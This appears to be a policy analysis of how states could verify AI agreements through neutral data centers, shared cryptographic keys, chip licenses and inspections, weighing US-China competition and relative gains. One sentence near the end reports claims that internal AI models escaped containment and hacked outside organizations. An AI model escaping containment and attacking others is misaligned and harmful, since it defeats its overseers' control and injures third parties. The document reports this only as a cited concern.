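Realists in international relations hold that states put their own security ahead of any institution. On this view, the infiltration of UNSCOM was predictable. An international body's staff have home countries, its largest members pay much of its budget, and it needs technology that only a few countries can supply, so a capable intelligence service will eventually infiltrate it. A leading AI state would then be giving its secrets to whichever rival was best at spying on the body, and a weaker state would fear that the leader controlled the body.

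If each state holds its own monitoring data, unequal power remains a problem, because a verifier needs other evidence to know which records to question. A country with satellites, hackers and informants can make a detailed accusation, while a country without them can only ask general questions. Suppose the United States accuses a smaller state of a secret training run and says that the evidence is too sensitive to publish. With no independent finding to cite, the accused state must either open its records to its accuser or refuse and look guilty. A leading state would face fewer such accusations, even if it cheated just as often.

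An international body can have the same weakness if it relies on governments for information. The one-way rule stops inspectors from passing secrets to an intelligence service, but the service still chooses which tips to give them. The Amorim panel thought it was an advantage that the UN and the IAEA could draw their own conclusions from satellite images. An AI body would similarly need its own analysts and some randomly chosen checks, so that it did not look only where the best-informed member told it to.

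The realist case for withholding data from an independent body is strongest for detailed records, which the body could leak. The best reason to have such a body is to deliver the verdict on compliance, because the other parties need to hear it from someone other than the accuser. Both concerns can be met if the body judges compliance without keeping the secret records, which is what a neutral data center is meant to allow.

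### The neutral data center

Harack and colleagues describe a facility under neutral control, perhaps run by a third country or an international institution. The prover and the verifier both inspect and monitor the facility, and they share physical control of it. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. After each test, both learn the verdict at the same time and the facility deletes the data.

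The data center's location matters even if both sides share control of the building. A government controls its embassy abroad, but the host country can still watch who goes in, restrict what equipment arrives, listen for signals and, at worst, seize the building by force. The verifier would worry about the secrecy of its tests and the honesty of the result if the center were in the prover's country, and the prover would worry about the security of its models if it were in the verifier's. Harack and colleagues therefore favor a host with no strong ties to either side. They also suggest building several centers in different countries, so that no host could demand concessions by threatening to shut down the only one. A second center could also repeat a disputed test.

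Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device at the site that can hold data, without asking the other. This would protect secrets if the host's army tried to seize the site, but it would also let a guilty prover stop a test that was about to expose it. The test could be repeated after a wipe, because the prover should still have the original data at home and the verifier still has the fingerprints. The agreement could require the prover to repeat the test at another center within days, and treat failure to do so as a violation.

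Some cases may need human judgment, for example when a program finds something suspicious but cannot tell what it is. Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors see parts of the data, with the prover's consent, and report only whether it shows compliance. Assessors would remember what they saw, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, they would live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

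Security is the main technical obstacle. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they know of no publicly available robust solution to the security problems. Letting two rivals inspect every part of the building makes those problems harder. The site could operate with no outside connections, but then neither side could monitor it remotely. The parties could encrypt the data so that neither could read it alone, but the site has to decrypt it to run the tests. Harack and colleagues accept that neutral data centers may prove infeasible, which would undermine several of their proposals.

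### Chips as a pledge against leaving

A neutral data center could also do ordinary AI work. Several states could move some of their training chips there, and the verification computers could sit in the same building, so the data would not have to leave the site. Inspectors would have fewer sites to check. The chips would also serve as collateral, because a state that left the agreement could lose them. Harack and colleagues suggest that states raise their contributions gradually and in step, so that each can see the others commit more before it adds to its own share.

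The size of the pledge depends on whether "in step" means equal numbers of chips or equal shares of each country's computing power. If China and the United States each placed 400,000 H100s in neutral territory, at roughly $31,000 each, both would risk about $12 billion. But on the estimates above, that would be 20 percent of China's computing power and only 3 percent of the United States', so the pledge would bind the United States less tightly. If each contributed 20 percent, the United States would have to send about 2.8 million chips abroad, worth nearly $90 billion.

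A large pledge also makes the host more important. Harack and colleagues argue that hosting verification computers gives a country little military or diplomatic power, which is plausible for a small site that only runs tests. But a host with millions of advanced chips on its territory would have something valuable to seize. The owners could wipe their data before a seizure but could not easily take the chips home.

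### Direct and indirect verification

Any of these arrangements can collect data through direct or indirect verification. In direct verification, a foreign state or international body examines the activity itself, for example by reading signed records from a data center. In indirect verification, a national regulator examines the activity, and outsiders check the regulator. Civil aviation, shipping and finance offer models for indirect verification. An international organization could certify that a country has put the agreed rules into its law, or experts from other countries could visit to assess how well it applies them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, uses such visits.

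Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer direct checks, which give them more reliable information, and provers to prefer indirect ones, which keep foreigners farther from their secrets. They recommend neither. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the chips would confirm the notice before granting access to them. If the notice goes only to the government, the system is indirect, and that government can delay telling anyone else or decide that the training run need not be reported.

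Indirect verification works well when governments want their companies to obey the rules. A national aviation authority, for example, wants its own airlines to be safe. But a government competing for the lead in AI may benefit when its strongest company breaks a limit on training, so its regulator has a reason to ignore the violation. The United States and China could pass the same certification but be bound very differently, depending on how independent their regulators were.

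Daley proposes a more direct system, in which a secretariat run jointly by the parties receives narrowly defined records, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for access when they do not match. National law would still require companies to produce the records, and the agreement would limit how long the secretariat could keep them. A national regulator could still do most of the routine work, provided that the monitoring devices sent their signed fingerprints to the regulator and the secretariat at the same time. This would prevent the regulator from rewriting the evidence of a violation, even if it chose to overlook the violation itself.

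## Splitting control of keys among states

A state can safely leave its monitoring records with a rival or a secretariat if whoever stores them cannot decrypt them alone. States could ensure this by splitting the decryption key, so that an agreed number of keyholders must act together to use it. They could also split the key that signs the licenses AI chips need in order to run. A keyholder whose share is needed can keep the monitoring data encrypted by refusing to cooperate, but refusing to help sign licenses would stop the chips.

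### How to share a secret

The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x (modulo 17)

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first two holders can subtract 10 from 13 to get the slope, then step back from 10 to 7. Any other pair can also find the line.

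The first holder, acting alone, knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 5 a slope of 5, and every other number up to 16 also fits exactly one slope. All 17 possible secrets therefore remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down.

A real key might be a number with about 77 digits. To require three holders, the dealer uses a curve that three points determine, and larger groups need curves determined by more points. Padlocks would be practical only for tiny groups. Shamir cites a puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists, but no fewer, must be able to open a cabinet, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

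The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. The line 7 + 5x gives new shares of 12, 0 and 5. A spy who stole the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would calculate the secret as 3 instead of 7.

However, the dealer has the whole key, and so does any computer that reassembles it. Some cryptographic protocols avoid this by letting the holders create their shares jointly and use them separately, so the complete key never exists in one place. Rival states would need such a protocol because neither would trust the other as dealer.

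### Who can block and who can collude

The voting rule decides how much power each share carries. Suppose the possible holders are the United States, China and three other countries.

| Rule | Who can block alone | Smallest group that can act | Equal for the two leaders? | Equal for all five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | The United States or China | The two together | Yes | No, the others have no key |
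| Three of five, one key each | Nobody | Any three | Yes | Yes |
| Both rivals plus one other | The United States or China | The two with any third country | Yes | No, a third country cannot block alone |
| All five | Anyone | All five | Yes | Yes |

Under a three-of-five rule, which looks fairest, other states can outvote either leader. If two of the other three states are American allies, the United States can act with them against China. The three smaller states can also act together against both leaders. In general, if a decision takes k of n votes, a state can block it alone only if it has more than n − k votes. Here a state would need three votes to block a decision, and each state has one.

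Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect major states to insist on a veto, because other countries might otherwise vote to slow down the chips or models that one state relies on, or to make a leading developer share its technology. Requiring unanimity would give every key holder a veto, but the state most tolerant of risk could then block any new restriction.

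Requiring signatures from both rivals and one other country prevents either rival from acting with only its allies, and prevents the two from acting by themselves. Shamir's method can do this by giving three shares each to the United States and China and one to each of three other countries, and requiring seven of the nine. But the other three would have little influence. If the five countries signed in random order, one of those three would supply the deciding signature only one time in ten.

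A state can also divide its own key among officials. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a treaty that requires agreement from two members of a Russian team and two members of an American one, where extra Americans cannot make up for a missing Russian.

A veto over reading data is much easier to accept than a veto over running chips. If China refuses to help decrypt its own chip logs, the logs stay encrypted and the parties can count the refusal as a failed check. If any three of five states could decrypt the logs, others could read them without China's consent. The parties could encrypt each site's records with a new key every day to limit the damage from any misuse.

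### Double encryption at the boundary

Two states can also each use a whole key of their own. Harack and colleagues describe hardware at a data center's boundary that encrypts outgoing files with one key from the prover and another from the verifier. For a newly trained model, the process would be:

1. The boundary hardware encrypts the model with both keys, so neither state can read a copy alone.
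2. The encrypted model goes to a neutral data center, where both sides allow the testing computers to decrypt it.
3. If the model passes, the verifier gives the prover the decryption key for that file.
4. The prover unlocks its own copy. The verifier still cannot read the model, because it never receives the prover's key.

The developer therefore cannot start using a model and argue about compliance later. It also has a strong reason to resolve any doubts quickly, because the locked model was expensive to train. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

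Holding a key gives the verifier leverage over the developer. It could invent a problem and refuse to release the key, and if the agreement collapsed, the developer might have to train the model again. The leading state would usually have the most valuable models locked up. One remedy would be to split the verifier's key among the verifier and two neutral holders and let any two of them release it. The neutral holders could then unlock a model that had passed verification, even if the verifier refused.

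Double encryption also has technical limits. The hardware must leave answers to customers readable, so it has to tell them apart from the files it should encrypt, and it faces the same smuggling risks as the network gateway. Encryption slows data transfers, sometimes substantially.

### Licenses that let chips run

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed operating licenses for chips, which would work like software subscriptions. A security module would keep a chip from running unless it had approved software and, where required, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. They estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. They proposed using the licenses first to enforce American export controls,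 which would make the scheme as one-sided as the Chip Security Act.

A later design, Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), spreads the lock across thousands of small circuits on each chip. Each circuit works as follows:

1. The circuit starts with no permission to run, generates a new random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs the number with its private key and returns it as a license.
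3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the chip and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Computing uses up the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops an essential part of the chip.

As in remote attestation, the random number prevents old replies from being reused. Letting permission expire is more reliable than sending an "off" signal, which might never reach a chip in a shielded room. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

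A basic license controls how much a chip computes but not what it computes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a more selective version in which chips start a large training run only after several parties have signed that job. The paper calls this speculative and suitable only for extreme cases. The parties would also need to know enough about the job to judge it, which brings back the problem of secrecy.

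### Where the licensing system sits

Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements. In one, the prover issues its own licenses on a system where the verifier can see every license. A hidden data center could not get licenses unnoticed, but the prover could leave the agreement and keep using all its chips. Of the three, this arrangement is the easiest for a leading state to accept, and it does the least to hold that state to its promises.

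If the verifier issues the licenses, the prover's chips stop working some time after it leaves the agreement. That gives the prover a reason to stay, but it also gives a rival power over the prover's economy while the agreement lasts. Two states could license each other's chips, so that each had something to lose.

A distributed system splits the power to issue licenses among several key holders under a voting rule, so no single office controls it. But if the rule requires every holder to sign, an attacker can stop all future licenses by destroying one holder's key.

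### A veto over a rival's chips

If the United States and China both had to sign licenses for each other's data centers, either could stop the other's AI services during a trade dispute by refusing to sign. The United States would have about seven times as much computing power at risk as China. Aarne and Petrie see a benefit in mutual vetoes because a state that is behind could use its veto to make the leader slow down or share technology, but that gives the leader a reason to refuse the arrangement.

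Limited license terms make a sudden shutdown less likely. If each license lasts 30 days and the parties renew it every ten, a state whose rival stops signing has at least 20 days to negotiate. But 32,000 chips can perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 days, twice the European threshold. Longer licenses protect honest states from blackmail but give cheaters more time.

Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every major state to approve a new set of rules, which might last three months, but letting a majority extend the old set if talks fail. With only three major states, however, two could still force concessions from the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly accept a stricter rule and secretly keep the old one on some of its chips. A signing device that numbered every approval might expose this, though its design needs more research.

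They also consider letting any one of several major states issue an operating license, so that a shutdown would require all of them to refuse. That would protect the leading states from each other, since each could always license its own chips. A smaller country without a key could still lose its computing power if the leading states agreed to cut it off, so the rule would bind only weaker states.

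A state that shuts down another's chips by withholding its signature can expect the same in return, which may deter shutdowns as mutual vulnerability deters nuclear attack. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility that states could reduce each other's chips in small, reversible steps, a less drastic response than a complete shutdown. Chips without a current license could also keep running small jobs, although Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

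Deterrence fails if one state secretly learns to bypass the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign for its rival and keep computing. In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rivals, cheating is worthwhile if

U × (1 − d) × w > 1

where U is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the state that cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe. With U at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, cheating pays once w passes 74 percent. Secretly unlocked chips could push w above that level, because the other state would need time to unlock its own. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that locks chips, since the victim of cheating could respond at once.

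### Lost keys

Holders can stop a system by accident, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research found in 2025. It had split the key to its online election among three trustees and, to guard against collusion, required all three shares to count the votes. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It then switched to a rule that requires only two of the three shares (Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key*, 2025).

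Suppose each state has an independent 2 percent chance of losing its key in a given year. A rule that requires both of two rivals' keys then has about a 4 percent chance of failing that year, and adding a requirement for one of three other states' keys barely changes the risk. A rule that requires any three of five keys fails about once in 13,000 years. Giving each leading state a veto therefore makes the system more fragile. If each state kept two independent copies of its key, the risk under the first two rules would fall to about 0.08 percent, but thieves would have more places to attack.

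Holders can replace lost or stolen shares only while enough good shares remain. If too many disappear, the holders cannot switch to a new licensing key, because in Petrie's design the chip permanently contains the public key that matches the old one. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different regions and using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that losing one key would not disable every chip.

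### Hidden control by the chip designer

Licenses raise the same suspicion of backdoors that arose over the H20, because a designer with a secret way around the voting rule could shut down a rival's chips or unlock its own country's. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

One proposal is to pass every command through two security processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if the results differ. Neither side could then secretly unlock a chip alone, but either could still lock one by making its processor give a different result. Each side could also build the protective casings for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each side build the other's license-checking processor, because a hidden flaw could let the builder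 restrict its rival's chips.

### A multinational key that already works

No group of states is known to have built or tested a shared licensing system for AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes multiparty control as something chipmaking states could require in the future. Nuclear weapons have locks that take more than one authorized person to open, but those people normally answer to the same government.

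The closest working example protects the internet's address system. Computers use a master key, the root key, to check that the system's top-level records are genuine. Seven volunteers at each of two American sites hold credentials for using it, and another seven people hold shares for recovering it, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. Normal use takes three of the seven credentials, and recovery takes five of the seven shares (BTW Media's *dnssec key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*). The volunteers meet four times a year for ceremonies that the organizers film. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists past and present holders from countries including Benin, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Uruguay.

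This arrangement has worked since 2010, so people from many countries can reliably share control of an important key. But the holders do not represent governments, both sites are in the United States, and no holder could gain a military advantage by skipping a ceremony. States could try the method first on keys for reading monitoring data, where a missing signature would delay a check but leave every chip running.

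## Whether equal inspection reveals more about the leader

Two rivals could make the same number of visits under the same rules and still learn very different amounts. A follower's engineers could copy what they saw in a more advanced data center, while the leader's engineers would mostly see methods they had already tried. Every inspected state risks exposing secrets, but the leader can also object that equal inspections would shrink its lead.

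### Why a state might refuse a deal that benefits it

This complaint comes from the realist theory of international relations. Realists think governments care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains from a deal compared with its rival, because a rival that gains more today may be a stronger enemy later. A competing school, neoliberal institutionalism, assumes that states care mainly about their own gains.

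CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in the European Commission's research database, credits Joseph Grieco with bringing relative gains into game theory in 1988. Grieco's formula for the value U that a state places on a deal is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap. (The letters have different meanings in Coe and Vaynman's model.) Grieco expected k to be higher toward an old adversary than toward an ally, and higher in security matters than in trade.

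Suppose an AI agreement would be worth 12 units to each side if nobody learned any secrets. Inspections then reveal some of the leader's methods, so the leader loses 2 units and the follower gains 2, while the leader learns nothing it can use. The deal is now worth 10 to the leader and 14 to the follower. The leader judges the deal by subtracting k times this 4-unit gap from its own gain. If k is 1, the result is 10 − 4 = 6, and the leader signs. If k is 3, the result is 10 − 12 = −2, and the leader refuses a deal that would have left it 10 units better off.

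The leader would accept the deal if inspections leaked little enough. If the leader loses 1 unit from inspections and the follower gains 1, their total gains are 11 and 13, and the deal is worth 5 to the leader even with k at 3. In this example, the leader would accept any leak worth less than about 1.7 units. The objection therefore supports limiting what inspectors can learn. It rules out inspection altogether only if nobody can make the leak small enough.

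Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed states' concern about the gap to their circumstances, without assuming that they dislike a rival's success for its own sake. The gap matters if the rival can turn its extra gains into force. States refuse unequal deals when war would do little enough damage to be a real option, but they can accept such deals when war would be ruinous. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an AI lead would matter most if it could weaken that deterrent, for example by helping one side find the other's missiles.

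Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter less when there are more than two. If a third state stays outside the deal and gains nothing, the average gain of the other two states is 7 from the leader's perspective. If the leader compares its own gain with that average, its value with k at 3 is 10 − 3 × (7 − 10) = 19. The follower still gains more than the leader, but both gain more than the outsider.

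AI fits this case poorly because the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute between them, so each is likely to compare itself mainly with the other. According to the CORDIS summary, Snidal's result may also fail for public goods, which benefit states whether or not they contribute. Safer AI is partly a public good. If the outsider gained 12 units from it without accepting any limits or inspections, the average would rise to 13 and the leader's value would fall to 1.

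### Whether a small lead could become permanent

An essay in Lawfare describes a belief, held by many people in Washington and the AI industry, that the winner of the AI race could gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance". Its writers oppose such a race, partly because the loser could face annihilation in a war. If the belief is right, k is very high and even a tiny leak could be unacceptable.

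Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other, and that an AI race one side could win outright may offer no such basis. Monitoring makes more sense for a leader that expects its advantage to be temporary. Such a leader might also want to avoid frightening its rival into an expensive emergency program, because the harm to both sides could outweigh the value of secrecy.

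By Epoch AI's measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has been as wide as 14 months since 2023 and has never closed. This record supports neither a permanent lead nor a quick end to one. It also cannot show what would happen if AI systems began to speed up AI research, since even a few months' lead might then grow, and it leaves out unreleased models.

The two governments may also want different things from AI. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing and health care, rather than to build artificial general intelligence. A rival with that goal might be less likely to use a leaked training method to seek dominance. But Chan added that China's military and security agencies had long sought AI for offensive as well as defensive purposes, so American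 officials could not safely set k at zero.

A leader that might fall behind also has something to gain from inspecting its rival. Suppose the two states have a 25 percent chance of swapping places soon after signing. The present leader can then expect a gain of 11 and its rival 13, and with k at 3 the deal is worth 5, the same improvement as halving the leak. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, describes several organizations in both countries as competing near the frontier. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in tests and safeguards "far from guaranteed". But the overall American lead has lasted more than three years, so Washington will probably put the chance of a swap well below 25 percent.

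### How far behind China is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. The lowest and highest figures come from different kinds of test.

CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December, which implies a gap of about six months. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was closer to a model from February. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 still performed significantly below the newest leading models in cyber tests, according to a joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

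The choice of questions has a large effect on how far apart models appear. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 percent and the American model Opus 4.8 at 90.9. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and Mythos Preview, another American model, scored 80.1. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the easiest tests no longer separate the top models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests to compare closed models with models whose weights anyone can download. The downloadable models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

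This helps explain why headlines disagree. In April, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on a Stanford study that found the performance gap had almost closed. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

The ranking can also change within weeks. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that the model had matched an earlier American model within 93 days. But it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

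All these figures are backward-looking, since they measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips, staff and methods, but it is the one a leak would change. Suppose both countries now progress at the same speed and the gap is seven months. A leaked method that made the follower's progress 20 percent faster would cut the gap to 4.6 months after a year.

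### What followers learn without inspectors

An inspection harms the leader only to the extent that it reveals what followers couldn't learn otherwise. Followers already learn a great deal from research papers, downloadable models and the public services of leading companies. By SemiAnalysis' measure, downloadable models matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and DeepSeek V3 matched the newer GPT-4o in about seven months. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

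Researchers disagree about how much of this progress comes from distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that new safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, and that it had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, cites Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of its own architecture, and notes that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their safeguards. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can invent a better architecture and still train on a rival's answers.

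Distillation moves far more data than a well-filtered inspection could. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would total about 92 gigabytes. An AI auditor that leaked at most 80 bits per session would need about nine billion sessions to leak that much. Filters protect short secrets less well, since the same auditor could leak a 20,000-bit page of training settings in 250 sessions.

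Theft is harder to measure, because a successful thief has no reason to disclose it. If civilian data centers are as vulnerable to capable states as Harack and colleagues think, refusing inspections does not make a leader's weights safe.

These other channels may be narrowing, though. American companies are making their models harder to distill, and since 19 November foreign data centers have needed a license to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Constantin reports that the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027, and that losing all access to foreign computing could stretch the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more. As followers find it harder to learn in other ways, anything they learn from an inspection becomes more valuable, which strengthens the leader's objection to equal inspection.

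### Which secrets matter most

The objection has different force for different secrets. The table gives a rough ranking, starting with the secrets most useful to a follower's developers.

| What an inspection could reveal | Value to a follower | What rivals already know | Who would probably lose more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Very high, because they improve every later model | Chinese developers publish many of theirs, leading American ones fewer | The United States |
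| Model weights | Very high, but falls as newer models appear | Most leading Chinese weights are public, most leading American ones are not | The United States |
| Cluster design | Moderate, and lower if the follower uses different chips | Suppliers describe the standard parts, but not each company's changes | The United States, slightly |
| Development schedules | Moderate for a few months, then little | Journalists and analysts can guess some of them | Depends on whose next model matters more |
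| Chip counts | Low for building models, high for military planning | American totals fairly well, Chinese totals much less well | China |

Training methods are more valuable to a follower than weights because it can use them again to train later models. Stolen weights would let the follower catch up immediately, but it would need chips to run the model and might still be unable to build the next one. A method that reduces the compute needed for training is particularly useful to a country with fewer chips, but a cluster design for Nvidia chips may be little help to a company that uses Huawei's.

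The ranking matters because different treaty rules expose different kinds of information. A limit on chips exposes chip counts and some of the cluster design, while a limit on training runs also risks exposing code and possibly weights. An American government worried about relative gains should therefore find a limit on chips easier to accept, even though the United States has far more chips to declare.

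### When the more closed state loses more

Soviet negotiators made the opposite complaint, that equal inspections favored the more open side. Moscow already learned a good deal about American forces from American budgets, congressional hearings and newspapers. American inspectors in the Soviet Union would see places their government knew very little about. Khrushchev thought more than three inspections a year would amount to spying.

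Suppose an inspection reveals ten facts about a country, and a rival already knows eight of them if the country is open but only three if it is closed. The rival then learns two new facts about the open country and seven about the closed one. If all facts are equally valuable, the closed country loses more. But if the open country is also the leader, and each of its secrets is worth five times as much, it loses 10 units of value while the closed country loses 7. In this example, the leader loses more than the follower when its secrets are worth more than 3.5 times as much.

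A weaker state can also have more to hide because it is weaker. Soviet generals, for example, were hiding disorder and waste. The United States could have learned from seeing these how hard to push in a crisis, even though it could not have copied anything useful.

China and the United States do not fit neatly into these roles. China has the more secretive government, but its AI companies are more open about their models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that almost all Chinese models are open source. The United States has a free press and publicly traded chip companies that report their sales, but its leading AI companies keep their best weights private. Both complaints can therefore be valid, because they concern different secrets.

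Chip counts are the clearest case of equal inspection revealing more about one side than the other. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end. Counting chips by serial number would replace that range with a single figure and might show American investigators which sellers had supplied the smuggled chips. China would learn much less from a count of American chips, so it would have good reason to say that equal access favored the United States in practice.

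### The case against signing

American opponents of a binding agreement worry about cheating as well as leaks. In *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary written before a summit between Trump and Xi, the Washington think tank R Street Institute favors talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limit on American companies. It argues that such a limit could let other countries catch up with the United States or overtake it.

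The commentary relies on two historical cases in which the state that stopped complying gained an advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without limits, the other powers had spent years designing their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, while other members complied.

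Neither treaty tests the kind of regime that AI verification researchers propose, because neither had routine inspections. The biological weapons case is good evidence against trusting signatures alone, but we can infer little from it about agreements such as the INF Treaty, under which inspectors visited declared sites for 13 years. Japan's withdrawal is more troubling, because inspectors cannot stop a state from leaving, and a state could complete a large training run much faster than Japan could build a battleship.

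The R Street Institute also contends that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It points out that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, and that a permitted research program looks the same as a forbidden one. Both points count against a treaty on models or research. But most verification proposals would count chips or FLOP, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can weigh a battleship. Tonnage still has one advantage over chips. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a limit on chips would become a worse measure of AI power unless the parties kept revising it.

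AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is much more confident that violations can be detected. It proposes inspectors who work alongside staff at AI companies and data centers, question employees and examine hardware by hand. They could make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. But employees know the training methods, which are among the secrets a follower would most want. The proposal therefore addresses the fear of cheating but gives the leader more reason to fear leaks.

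MacCarthy and Schonander try to avoid the bargaining problem. They also oppose a binding treaty, and want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its actions conditional on the other's. Their precedent is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already favored that policy, so the two had to negotiate only when and where to announce it. Relative gains matter less in a technical exchange because each side chooses what to share, but for the same reason, neither side gets evidence that the other is showing restraint.

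People who want their country to stay ahead in AI may still accept limits. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favors tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. McGuire would still accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" as part of safety agreements that also constrained China.

Other supporters of an agreement emphasize dangers that the leader shares. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that researchers need more time to learn how to control advanced AI, and that the two governments can help provide that time. It cites recent cases in which companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked outside organizations. A leading state is also exposed to such accidents, perhaps before others are, because its companies build the most capable systems. If avoiding them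 added 6 units to each side's gain in the original example, the leader would gain 16 and the follower 20. With k at 3, the leader would value the deal at 16 − 12 = 4 and sign it, even though the leak was as large as before.

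## Terms that could make equal burdens acceptable to leaders

A leading state that refuses equal inspection might accept it on different terms. For example, it could reveal its records later, open its less sensitive sites first, or get chips or trade concessions in return. Each of these terms helps some states more than others, and several weaken the checks.

### Matched steps and delayed disclosure

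Phasing an exchange limits how much a state can lose if the other cheats. Suppose two states each promise the other information worth 10 units. If one delivers everything and the other holds back, the honest state loses 10. If they proceed in ten matched steps, each can stop as soon as its rival fails to deliver, so neither can lose more than 1. A state has little reason to deliver on the final step, but routine checks with no end date avoid this problem.

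Scher and colleagues sketch one possible sequence of steps in an appendix to the MIRI draft treaty. Washington and Beijing would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They would then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, leaving out weights and algorithms, and give notice of large training runs. In a third stage, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The treaty would take effect only after that stage.

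Early stages without limits favor whoever is ahead. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, two years in which states only declare their runs would allow runs 25 times as large as today's. A low cap introduced after that could preserve a wider gap between the leader and other states.

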